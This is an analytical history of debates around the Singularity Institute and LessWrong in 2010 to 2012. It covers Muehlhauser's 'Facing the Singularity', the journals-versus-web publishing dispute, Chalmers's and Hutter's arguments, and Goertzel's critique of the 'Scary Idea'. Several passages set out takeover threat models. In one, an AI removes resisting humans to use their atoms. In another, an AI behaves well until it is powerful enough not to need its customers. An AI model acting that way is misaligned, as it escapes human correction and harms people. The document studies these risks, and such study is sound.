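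Another objection appeared on LessWrong itself, where *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raised the possibility that each gain in intelligence takes more computing power and time than it is worth. A rational machine would then do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it has, or to get better sensors. This is the fizzle case from Yudkowsky's later report, and Good's paragraph does not rule it out. Zeb, who had struggled with the line of retreat, had a more general doubt. He reasoned that if people are less than a century from a Singularity, someone else in such an old and large universe should have reached one already, and we would either see it or be living inside it. This assumes that intelligent life is common. If nobody else has got as far as we have, a Singularity could be near even though we see no sign of an earlier one.

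### What the machine would want

Muehlhauser introduced the problem of goals in *Value is Complex and Fragile* with a story about a friend who needed a bike the same day and gave the search to an assistant working remotely from India. Her first results came from all over the world. Once he had limited the search to Oxford, she offered expensive bikes, then children's bikes, then some in need of repair. Muehlhauser used the story to show how much an ordinary request leaves unsaid. He wrote that people usually fill the gaps because they evolved to want similar things, and that a machine would not. The example is awkward because the assistant was human and shared the same evolution.

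His main example is the Outcome Pump, a device imagined by Yudkowsky that makes some outcomes more probable than others without understanding anything. You are in a wheelchair and your mother is trapped in a burning building. When you ask the Pump to get her out, the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You press the Regret Button, which rolls back time, and forbid explosions. This time she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, you ask for her to be sitting unharmed in the chair next to you. Thirteen firemen rush in. One saves her, and all the others die or suffer crippling injuries.

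The story shows that no short list of instructions covers everything a person cares about, but a machine may not need a complete list. Muehlhauser conceded that because the brain is finite, some finite description of how a person judges outcomes must exist, and that an AI could in principle use it to work out what that person would say about a new case. The difficulty then is getting the machine to find that description and act on it.

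He held that value is also fragile, so losing one part could ruin the whole. A machine that understood everything people enjoy except their dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience for ever. But he quoted Yudkowsky's qualification that not every loss would be fatal, and he had no way of estimating how many would be. Commenters on the essay behind the chapter had already questioned how unusual human values are. One of them argued in *What is human morals and metamorals?* that anything that evolves must be fragile and will therefore come to value protecting itself, so natural minds might share some of our values even if a designed mind could want only paper clips.

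Muehlhauser concluded that because nobody has ever decoded a whole human value system, any superhuman AI built tomorrow would have "a disastrously incomplete value system". This also requires assuming that every approximation within reach would be disastrous and that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. The Outcome Pump has a Regret Button, but he later warned that humanity "may not get a second chance". The second assumption is plausible if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within days. In a slow takeoff, people would have years to notice its mistakes. The argument about values therefore depends on the argument about takeoff speed, which was weaker.

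Kaj Sotala, who had analysed the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for the institute, defended the central point when a critic attacked the academic version, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) read the paper as an argument for laymen, who might think that one simple rule in plain English would be enough. AI researchers should mostly know already that concepts are complicated and depend on context, and human happiness is one such concept. On that reading, the argument is correct and fairly modest. It shows that teaching a machine human values is as hard as the rest of AI, but not that engineers who had solved the rest would fail at this part.

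Muehlhauser drew a stronger conclusion in chapter 6. He started with an eBay programmer's remark on American public radio that a real superintelligence would be much worse than the *Terminator* films, because "All the people are dead." To explain why, Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's point that an AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. People would resist, so removing them quickly would help the AI achieve most goals.

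This reasoning is strong for goals with no natural end, such as producing as much oil as possible, because there is always a use for more matter and energy. It is weaker for a goal that a machine can finish. An AI asked for one proof might stop once it had it, though it might also keep using resources to check for mistakes. Engineers will also try to pick good goals and may get close, whereas the phrase "most goals" suggests that they pick at random. Muehlhauser's illustrations add little. He cited a news item from the Russian broadcaster RT for the claim that a laboratory-made bird flu could kill half of humanity, then said that neither this scenario nor his other one, a nuclear attack, was especially likely.

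### Differential intellectual progress

*The AI Problem, with Solutions* presents the remedy. Muehlhauser compared humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain top that will soon roll down one side or another. One side leads to extinction and another to a stable world dictatorship that halts science, though he thought the dictatorship unlikely. He supported a controlled intelligence explosion.

To get there he recommended differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this means solving the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety before anyone can build a superhuman machine. The principle concerns the order of discoveries, so someone who wants faster progress overall can accept it as easily as someone who wants slower progress.

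Muehlhauser described a race between research on AI's abilities and research on AI safety, which abilities research was winning because humanity was putting more effort into it. But which side is winning also depends on how much work each still needs. Suppose superhuman AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 100 a year, while safety needs 100 units and gets 5 a year. AI would arrive in ten years and safety in twenty. Safety would come first if it got just over 10 units a year, still only about a tenth of the work going into AI, or if it needed only 40 units in total. Nobody had estimates of how much work either side needed, so Muehlhauser could show that safety was neglected but not that it was losing.

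He made the idea concrete with four open problems.

- **Self-modification.** An AI that rewrites its own way of deciding has to be confident that the new version will serve its goals. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets in the way, because a formal system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasons by formal proof would have trouble vouching for a successor that reasons the same way.
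- **Changing concepts.** Programmers write a goal in terms of the things an AI believes in. If it later adopts a better theory of the world in which those things do not exist, the goal may no longer mean anything.
- **Learning what people want.** Existing methods for inferring preferences were too limited. One alternative was to let people think about their own values for a very long time, perhaps as brain emulations.
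- **Uncertainty about values.** If AI arrives before philosophers agree, it needs a way to act under moral uncertainty. Bostrom had proposed a kind of parliament, in which rival moral theories bargain with one another.

These are real research questions, which makes the chapter more useful than a general warning. They also show where the two kinds of research are hard to separate. Muehlhauser noted that work on brain emulation might help someone build a dangerous AI modelled on the brain before the safe route was ready. Better methods for learning people's preferences would also help a company sell its products.

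For the present, Muehlhauser advised readers to give money to organisations such as his own institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and to persuade AI researchers, philanthropists and "smart young people" to take safety seriously. He did not conceal that the first piece of advice would have benefited his employer, but he did not discuss it either. One reader thought the whole plan was hopeless because people have been bad at controlling the side effects of new technologies in advance, even in energy production, where the damage builds up very slowly. That is a fair objection to expecting success. Muehlhauser could answer only that a small chance was worth taking, and the argument then depends on how small the chance is.

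### The utopia at the end

*Engineering Utopia* describes what people would gain, including an end to pain, ageing and poverty, and simulated worlds to live in. Muehlhauser argued that nothing in physics forbids any of this. That shows it is possible, but he also confidently described what life would be like, even though he had argued three chapters earlier that nobody can write down what people value. He wrote that citizens would still face challenges and grow more fulfilled over time. He also blamed poverty largely on poor allocation of resources, but his solution was machines that make goods abundant, which would address a shortage better than poor allocation.

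He quoted Hanson to suggest that change could come fast. Hanson had counted nine doublings of the economy in the hunting age, seven in the farming age and ten so far in the industrial age. If the number of doublings is similar in each age, the next transition is due. Hanson had used figures like these to argue against Yudkowsky's idea of a single runaway machine.

Readers contributed more to this chapter than to most others. Nesov asked for a warning that the chapter gave only a lower limit, and that the real outcome would probably be completely different and "much less anthropomorphic". Muehlhauser added one almost in Nesov's words. Someone else then asked why a future designed around human preferences should turn out less human. The warning includes no answer to that question. Another reader thought that "a life without pain" would frighten people who love sad music, and suggested promising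 an end only to involuntary suffering.

He left one error in the chapter. To show how far humanity had come, he wrote that the average person once "couldn't expect to live much past age thirty". A reader called alicey objected that a low average hides two very different groups. If half of all children die at one and the rest live to sixty, life expectancy at birth is about thirty, but a fifteen-year-old can expect to reach sixty. Carl Shulman agreed that deaths in infancy and childhood were the main reason the figure was low. An anonymous commenter disagreed, and alicey provided references. The argument doesn't depend on the claim, but a historian or demographer would have corrected it before publication.

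### What the informal form gained and lost

One reader said the book had shorter sentences and was "much easier to read" than an earlier LessWrong post by Muehlhauser on the same material, though the post defined its terms more precisely. Another reader found the Spock chapter so accessible that he shared it on Facebook. The book opens with Muehlhauser's loss of faith, which an academic article would be unlikely to do, but it is useful to know how he came to his views and how quickly. Volunteers could also translate the text without waiting for a publisher.

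Corrections were quick, but most were small. Readers found broken links, a misspelling that Muehlhauser said he had made all his life, and a slip he had copied from Legg along with the definition. When someone asked whether the Singularity would really be more important in Earth's history than the origin of life, he changed the front page, which now refers to "our history". Comments that affected the argument had less influence. Tallinn's qualification stayed on the discussion page, where people who had only the ebook would never see it. The main exceptions are Nesov's warning and the rewritten chapter 13, where Muehlhauser had spotted the problem himself. A referee who could delay publication could have insisted on an answer to the objection about returns.

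Muehlhauser was writing for people new to the subject, but he asked for comments on LessWrong, where most readers already knew the ideas. One member wasn't sure how well a newcomer would cope with the book and offered to try it on a friend. Muehlhauser welcomed the offer and wished he had more time to test the book on its intended readers.

The book's *Bibliography* makes it look more independent of LessWrong than it is. It lists 46 works, including psychology papers, books on probability and three episodes of *Star Trek*, and only one is by Yudkowsky. Yet the chapter on biases alone has more than a dozen links to LessWrong posts, and the chapter on values, which has no footnotes, consists largely of long quotations from Yudkowsky's essays. None of these posts appears in the bibliography. Muehlhauser did not hide these sources, since anyone online could follow the links. But a reader who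 relied on the bibliography to judge how much support the central claims had outside the community would get the wrong impression.

Outsiders did not always distinguish self-published work from reviewed publications. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, credits him with dozens of published articles and names two, the "Singularity FAQ" and "Facing The Singularity".

The website, like LessWrong's About page, now mixes texts of different dates. Chapter 6 is still dated 15 December 2011, but in it Muehlhauser uses the book's later title and cites a radio report he consulted in November 2012. The old front-page text survives because he pasted it into the LessWrong discussion page. It includes the statement that "the human era will be over", which is no longer on the front page. The statement annoyed one reader, who thought a good Singularity would start a more humane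 era.

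## Journals or the web: the dispute of 2011–2012

In early 2011, before he wrote "Facing the Singularity" for newcomers, Muehlhauser argued on LessWrong that the Singularity Institute should publish in mainstream journals. The institute had accepted him as a Visiting Fellow but did not yet employ him. He soon posted four arguments for the other side in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). In June 2012, LessWrong member Alyssa Vance posted eleven reasons why academic papers are a poor place to discuss ideas. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, defended papers and said he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts.

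### What the institute had published by 2011

Muehlhauser estimated that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally. He concluded that on the most important issues, the field had not quite caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking from about 2001. He thought one cause might be that the institute, after ten years, had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals, which left academics little chance to build on its ideas.

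The comparison with 2001 is hard to accept as it stands. Muehlhauser was faulting academics for lagging behind work that Yudkowsky himself had declared obsolete, along with everything else he wrote up to 2002. Muehlhauser also decided for himself which issues were the most important.

His statement about journals leaves out academic books. Yudkowsky had two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. One was about biases in judging such risks and the other about AI. The chapter he had finished in 2002 had also come out in an edited volume in 2007. Outside editors had therefore accepted three of his texts, and the institute was less cut off from academic publishing than Muehlhauser's post might suggest.

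He gave five reasons for going further.

1. Many donors can tell a journal article from a conference paper, and would think more of an institute that published in journals.
2. Its views would look "less cult-like".
3. Staff would spend less time on questions such as why nobody simply programs an AI to maximise human happiness. They could point to a short answer with references, where they now had to send people to dozens of blog posts that depended on one another.
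4. Able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky, or who would not risk their time on unreviewed work, might make progress on Friendly AI.
5. Critics would find mistakes, and the institute could correct them.

Reasons 1 and 2 are about reputation, and a paper could improve the institute's reputation even if its referees missed every error. Only reason 5 depends on journals being good at finding errors. Muehlhauser believed in all five, but the later argument was mostly about reputation and readers.

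Muehlhauser admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal and said he was passing on advice from published authors. They recommended reading hundreds of articles to absorb the style, then sending a third draft to the philosophers whose work it discussed, who would probably reply within a month or two. They also advised beginners to try less prestigious journals first. Muehlhauser called the work "a godawful slog" and suggested that someone with brilliant ideas and no patience should team up with someone who enjoyed research. When readers proposed dividing the labour among volunteers, he agreed that anyone with access to a university library could collect papers, but he doubted that many people could write one.

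Some readers took the post as an ultimatum to the institute, so he added a note at the top saying that it wasn't. In a later note he said that by "philosophy journals" he had meant cognitive science journals, because he considered philosophy and cognitive science basically the same subject.

### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

To show what journals would require, Muehlhauser imagined helping Yudkowsky in 2004 to write up Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want under better conditions. They would first have to say which debate they were joining. About two dozen works on how to give an AI ethical goals already existed, under names such as "artificial morality" and "computational ethics", but Yudkowsky's text has no references.

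The vocabulary came next. Yudkowsky had explained "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In his terms, your decision is to take A, and your volition is to have B. Philosophers already had words for this: you want the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and you are mistaken about the means. Many of them had also written about what a person would want if fully informed, and a referee would expect a paper to use one of the existing accounts or explain why none would do. Yudkowsky also wrote "spread" for what a philosopher would call uncertainty, and "muddle" for inconsistency.

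Muehlhauser's main complaint was about substance as well as wording. Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" for correcting your mistake about the boxes, which leaves what you want unchanged. He also used it for working out what you would want after your ends themselves had changed, because you had become wiser and "grown up farther together" with everyone else.

The distinction affects how hard the proposal is to carry out. An AI can correct a mistake about boxes just by knowing where the diamond is. To work out what you would want if you had grown up differently, it also has to decide which changes would make you wiser rather than merely different, and facts about diamonds don't settle that. A reader who applies the easy example to the hard case may think that Yudkowsky has explained more than he has. The unfamiliar vocabulary hid this gap, which a good referee would probably have noticed.

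One commenter on the post asked whether someone who published an idea in a philosophy journal, so that academics could discuss it "without losing face", would then have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it. Another replied that good philosophical writing is only as technical as it needs to be, and can even be fun. Muehlhauser cited Bostrom's journal articles on similar subjects, which he found easy to follow. Muehlhauser went on to write both kinds of text himself.

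### Delay and cost

Vance complained that papers take months or years to appear. A commenter on Muehlhauser's list of reasons against journals had already linked to waiting times for several journals, and put the average at well over a year. Muehlhauser replied that the institute usually put its papers on its website as soon as they were written, so nobody had to wait for the printed version. This is a good answer for people who follow the website, but anyone who reads only peer-reviewed work still has to wait.

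He also argued that research on Friendly AI did not depend on papers, since nearly all of it took place in conversation, by email or on forums. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and they had covered more than a twenty-page paper could because they already agreed on a great deal of background. Nobody had written up that background, so outsiders could not read or dispute it, which made the conversation hard to check. Other research fields also develop their ideas in conversation first, as he pointed out, but researchers there normally have to write them down before anyone counts them as results.

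Muehlhauser's 2011 list mentioned the time, money and expertise that a journal article takes. One reader asked how much of this was extra, since a careful article takes a lot of work in any format. Vance thought the extra work could be enormous, having just heard from a graduate student about a paper that took hundreds of additional hours over a full year to get published. Muehlhauser answered that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals. Nobody at the institute needed a publication to keep a job. If a journal wanted thirty hours of changes that the authors thought useless, they would send the paper somewhere else.

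That does reduce the burden, but it also gives referees less influence. Peer review catches errors partly because the author has to satisfy the referees. An author who can always withdraw the paper will make the changes he agrees with, and he is least likely to accept corrections to mistakes he can't see himself.

### Readers and reputation

Vance wrote that hardly anyone reads most academic publications and that most people outside universities can't get hold of them. Muehlhauser had similarly claimed in 2011 that the same article seemed to attract more attention on a website than in a journal. He agreed that far more people read the institute's papers on its site than in print.

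In 2011, a commenter on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* found on Google Scholar that both of Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapters had more citations than his self-published introduction to Bayes' theorem, which was years older. This counts against a simple preference for the web, though citations measure only academic attention, and the chapters were also free online. Publishing academically and also offering a free copy may have worked better than doing either alone.

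Vance asked why not skip the journal and publish on the website, if that was what most people read. Muehlhauser said that busy people use peer review to decide what to read. Famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month and cannot study them all. He thought such a person would be more likely to read the paper he wrote with Helm than *Creating Friendly AI*, even though none of the authors worked at an elite university.

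Vance suspected that many scientists who cited the lack of peer review would have ignored the institute anyway, and asked who had joined the community because of papers. Muehlhauser was still collecting names and did not have permission to share most of them. He gave two, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had become interested in existential risk through Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste". These two cases are thin evidence for the institute's plan, because Bostrom wrote the article at a university but also put his papers online, so the cases do not show that peer review made the difference.

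Another member gave a more useful answer, saying that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the field, partly because they had passed peer review but mostly because they were clearer, more rigorous and more self-contained than almost anything else he had found on the subject. Vance pointed out that anyone can write that way without a journal, and suggested well-organised posts with proper references. Muehlhauser replied that this takes much more effort than she supposed, that Yudkowsky found it very difficult, and that an author who had done the work might as well submit the result. He valued papers partly because he had to write more clearly in them.

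One member said that even having to open a PDF put him off, nearly as much as having to pay. Muehlhauser, who preferred PDFs, had asked his typesetters what web versions would cost and decided that the institute couldn't justify the expense yet.

### Does a correct argument need a referee?

In the 2011 discussion, someone quoted a conference speaker who held that work without peer review deserves no more attention than the ramblings of a crank. Another member replied with the example of Grigori Perelman, the Russian mathematician who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces. Perelman posted his proof on a preprint server in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal.

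The example supports both sides. Mathematicians read the proof because it was important and Perelman was already known in the field. Other mathematicians then published full accounts of it with academic presses and journals. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had promised a prize for a solution, required such published accounts to go unchallenged for some years before it would offer him the money.

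Any sufficiently skilled mathematician can check every step of Perelman's proof, but nobody could check in 2011 whether the returns on machine self-improvement would hold up. Readers of such a forecast had to rely more on the author's judgement and on whether he had described the evidence fairly. One commenter said a main purpose of peer review was to stop authors from making unreasonable claims, misstating their opponents' positions or citing only the literature that suits them. A reader from another field cannot easily catch these faults alone, so by this reasoning the institute needed referees more than Perelman did.

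Journals are also an imperfect guide to truth. Muehlhauser wrote in 2011 that they are averse to novelty, and another member warned that reading only published work exposes a person to publication bias, since journals prefer striking results. Vance argued that papers break a LessWrong rule against choosing a conclusion before looking for arguments, because they state their conclusions in the abstract. Two readers replied that researchers usually write the abstract last, and one thought the real problem was that negative results are hard to publish. A preference for positive results does give authors a reason to oversell their work, but LessWrong's karma system gives them one too.

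When Vance asked what the institute's papers were for, Muehlhauser listed five purposes. The papers would interest people whom cheaper methods did not reach, save the time of explaining everything in person, earn prestige, prove that the institute could do serious research, and make its staff write clearly. He noticed that he had not thought to include original research, and decided not to add it. He did not list finding errors either, although inviting criticism had been one of his reasons in 2011. He still thought that peer review often improved a paper, but this was no longer one of his main reasons for publishing.

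### One chapter through both systems

Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that Springer published in 2012, and posted drafts on LessWrong while they worked on it. Readers there could comment on one complete draft while the book's referees were reviewing it. Because refereeing is private, only the readers' suggestions can be compared with the changes to the text. Muehlhauser said that he used the helpful part of the referees' feedback on his two chapters in the book, ignored the rest, and ended up with significantly better papers.

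Muehlhauser followed his own advice about references in the chapter. He posted only its opening part in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, but that part already cites more than fifty works, while the whole of "Facing the Singularity" lists 46. Two of the cited works were by sceptics writing for the same book. One sceptic denied that there would be a singularity, and the others expected progress to slow down. Muehlhauser and Salamon responded that they would not assume that progress accelerates. This avoids a dispute about technological trends before human-level AI, but the explosion itself still depends on the returns to self-improvement after that point.

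| Subject | In a draft | Readers' comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of human-level AI | A "significant probability" within a century | It doesn't clearly follow from the evidence; give a probability distribution | The printed abstract has a "substantial chance" before 2100, still without a number |
| What happens next | AI will probably lead "rather quickly" to superintelligence | The singularity is described as if it were certain to happen | The abstract has a "good chance" of vastly superhuman AI |
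| Tools that improve research | A comparison with drugs that enhance thinking | Such drugs are unimpressive; use backhoes | The authors used backhoes |
| Data for training | No mention of growing disk capacity | Cite Kryder's law, the trend in disk storage | The authors cited it, and another reader objected that larger disks do not create useful data |
| Acting under uncertainty | The results of our choices depend on whether AI comes soon | Say instead that each choice already implies a prediction | The authors adopted the suggestion almost word for word |
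| Predicting accidents | A 1975 study foresaw details of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident | None that led to the change | The authors cut the sentence |

Most of the comments were about wording. One reader went through the opening almost line by line and objected to the statement that the singularity "is" of great practical interest. The reader called this "dark arts", LessWrong slang for manipulative rhetoric, because nobody knows whether the singularity will happen. Another commenter had never read an article about AI, and "Facing the Singularity" had lacked readers of this kind. This reader thought that three paragraphs on what the authors were not going to argue made them look defensive from the start.

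The prospect of print also made the authors cautious about the sentence on nuclear accidents, which they had been willing to post. In an early draft, they had used Norman Rasmussen's study of reactor safety as an example of successful prediction, and wrote that he completed it before any nuclear accident had occurred. That was wrong, as a reactor at Windscale in England had caught fire in 1957. Muehlhauser later explained that they dropped the passage partly because they had no time to check it. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* later investigated the case and concluded that it had little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI.

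### The evidence for its three claims

Muehlhauser and Salamon made claims about the chances of human-level AI and of an intelligence explosion after it. They also claimed that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

They considered two routes for the first claim. Whole-brain emulation mostly needs better versions of existing technologies, such as microscopes, automatic scanning and computer models of neurons, so they thought its arrival was easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI. A reader pointed out that this helps predict only the latest likely date. If we know that scaling up present methods would eventually work, we can estimate when that would be finished, but a discovery could still bring the date forward.

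They admitted that nobody knew what it would take to build an AI without copying the brain, and cited research showing that experts often predict little better than chance. They therefore relied on neither intuition nor expert opinion. Instead, they listed things that might slow progress, such as running out of easy discoveries, and things that might speed it up, such as better hardware and larger datasets. But they had no way to weigh one list against the other, which may be why the newcomer could not see how they had reached their conclusion.

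In the draft, Muehlhauser wrote that we cannot say how long it will take to build an AI because we do not know what groundwork is needed to understand general intelligence. In one of the best comments, a reader replied that this applies only to a transparent AI, one whose programmers largely understand its code, and that people might build an opaque one without ever understanding intelligence. Deep learning has since produced its strongest systems in roughly this way, although the reader was making a logical point and did not predict the method.

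To support the second claim, the authors listed the advantages of software over brains. A program can run on more hardware, copy itself and edit its own code, and its copies can share the same goals. As evidence that more hardware would help, they cited the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans, which is about 0.35. That correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in IQ (0.35² = 0.1225), so it is modest evidence that a bigger machine would be much cleverer.

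Readers found an inconsistency in the chapter, which used Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources. If an AI doubles its hardware and achieves twice as much, the ratio does not change, so by that definition the AI has become more powerful but no more intelligent. One member suggested separating the resources used for thinking from those, such as money, that widen the choice of actions. A candidate with money could solve a puzzle by bribing the examiner, for example, without being cleverer than the other candidates.

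The authors, like Shulman in 2008, expected the copies to avoid the conflicts that limit human teams. The reader also objected that the copies would share blind spots, so a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Identical researchers could divide up a known task efficiently, but they would be worse at finding a line of research that none of them thought promising. How much this matters depends on whether progress in AI needs more labour or more variety.

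They based the third claim on the same reasoning about goals that Muehlhauser was giving newcomers, and they recommended keeping safety research ahead of capabilities research. One reader hoped that the market would achieve much of this, since customers would not buy unsafe machines. That works for dangers customers can see before they buy, but not for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need their money.

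The book printed a reply by Hanson after the chapter. He argued that the problem Muehlhauser and Salamon described was old and not peculiar to AI. People's power and values have changed throughout history, and faster as growth sped up. When change is fast enough, people live to see descendants who are more powerful than they are and want different things. The old may well dislike this, but Hanson saw it as a conflict between generations that changes little if the descendants are artificial.

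Hanson was right that Muehlhauser and Salamon needed to explain why control over machine descendants is justified when most people would object to the same control over their grandchildren. But he overlooked a difference in degree. Children inherit much of their parents' nature and upbringing, so values usually change gradually, while Muehlhauser and Salamon feared a machine that might share no human values from the start. Hanson also left their first two claims unchallenged, and if an explosion took only days, there would be no time for the bargaining by which generations normally settle their differences. The book includes Hanson's objection with the chapter, whereas the ebook of "Facing the Singularity" did not include Tallinn's.

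### Journals had already begun

The philosopher David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, before Muehlhauser's first post about journals, so not all of this literature was work done before peer review. Muehlhauser named Chalmers, along with Good and Yudkowsky, as a writer who had convinced him.

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

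1. Unless a "defeater" gets in the way, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that, again with the same exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long if no defeater prevents it.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a war or a decision not to continue. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than a prediction of foom, and someone who accepts every step of his argument can still expect a soft takeoff.

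Chalmers's argument depends mostly on premise 3, just as Good's depends mostly on the corresponding step. Chalmers named its main assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered diminishing returns as a reason the thesis might fail. His account was clearer than most of what the web writers had produced on the question by then. Yudkowsky and Hanson had spent weeks on it in 2008 without stating the assumption as plainly. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote more than Chalmers about the evidence for particular technologies and less about the logic.

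Publishing in a journal also brought Chalmers critics who would probably never have commented on LessWrong. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses from philosophers, AI researchers and others, followed by his reply. Hanson, one of the contributors, again compared the problem to a conflict between generations. The exchange took about two years, compared with a few weeks for the debate on Overcoming Bias, but the critics had a complete argument to respond to from the start.

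One of the responses was "Can Intelligence Explode?" by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who credited Chalmers with the first comprehensive philosophical treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a simulated society and everything around it runs a thousand times faster, its members notice nothing, because their clocks have sped up too. People outside see a thousand years of its history pass in a year, but nobody in the society has necessarily become cleverer. Yudkowsky's calculation in "Staring into the Singularity" describes an explosion of speed but lacks the increase in intelligence that Hutter's distinction requires for an intelligence explosion.

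Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. He and Legg had developed a formal measure that scores an agent by how well it does across many different environments, in which it receives observations, chooses actions and earns rewards. The measure has a maximum, so by that definition intelligence cannot grow without limit. The maximum could still be so far above human intelligence that it would make no practical difference to the danger, and Good's argument never required intelligence to be infinite.

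Meanwhile, academics had found some of the web texts without the help of journals. Chalmers's article used a calculation from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". In 2011 a commenter reported reading a Rutgers University philosophy dissertation about how to act when you are unsure what is right. Its author named three inspirations, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussed Yudkowsky at the greatest length. The dissertation's author found it useful to read about strategies that help with a wide range of goals, whichever of them turn out to be right.

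## Outside criticism and the institute's replies, 2010–2012

The most detailed criticism of the Singularity Institute in these years also appeared on the web. Ben Goertzel published his on his blog in 2010. Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, wrote to AI researchers from 2011 and put their answers on the site. In May 2012 Karnofsky argued against donating to the institute. He posted the argument only on LessWrong because he thought everyone interested would see it there. The institute accepted much of his criticism of how it was run but rejected most of what he said about AI.

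### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel was for a time the institute's Director of Research, though he directed only OpenCog there, and he was still an adviser when he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Shortly before, commenters on a post about OpenCog had said they hoped the project would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One of them compared building AGI without being 100% sure of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

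Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who moves towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the claim, so he put one together from things he had often heard people at the institute say.

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
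2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift into something with no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

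He agreed that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true. He found the claim about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. Human values had kept changing and took many forms, and he took this as a sign that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

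His point about values can be answered the same way as Hanson's comparison with earlier generations, because a machine need not inherit anything from people. His point about takeoff is stronger, because the Scary Idea requires that people get no useful warning, and the institute had not shown that they would get none.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because such a proof would rest on assumptions about physics, which scientists keep revising, and because nobody knows how to turn "safe" into a mathematically precise goal. Yudkowsky later complained that the institute was caricatured as hoping to escape uncertainty through proof, and he tentatively traced the caricature to Goertzel. He said that proving an AI's goals stay stable as it rewrites itself only gives the AI a chance of working, since pursuing most of the goals that could be proved stable would still kill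 everyone. Both men thought a proof would not be enough, but they disagreed about whether one was necessary.

Goertzel wanted researchers to experiment with early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and form a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. Engineers usually learn this way, and it works as long as people can control the early systems. If they lost control of one, they might have no chance to correct the mistake. Goertzel acknowledged that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would reject his plan for this reason.

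The essay reached LessWrong quickly. The post *Ben Goertzel* (2010) quoted the core of the argument and thanked Kruel for the pointer. By 1 November, three days after the essay appeared, another member had linked to it in "What I would like the SIAI to publish". The institute was slower to respond, and Muehlhauser's published dialogue with Goertzel dates from January 2012.

### Kruel asks the researchers

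Goertzel wrote that most AI researchers would find his approach sensible. Kruel tried to find out what researchers thought. In his standard email, he said he wanted to learn about "the academic perception" of AGI and its possible risks, and asked for permission to publish the answers. The lists and edit history of LessWrong's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* include at least 28 people, among them the Stanford AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the logician Pat Hayes, the statistician Larry Wasserman, and the brain emulation researcher Randal Koene.

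*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves the last version of the questions. Respondents were asked to assume that no catastrophe would halt progress, and to give the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. They were also asked how much harder it would be to go beyond that level, how quickly a machine might do so by modifying itself, and how likely it was to lead to human extinction.

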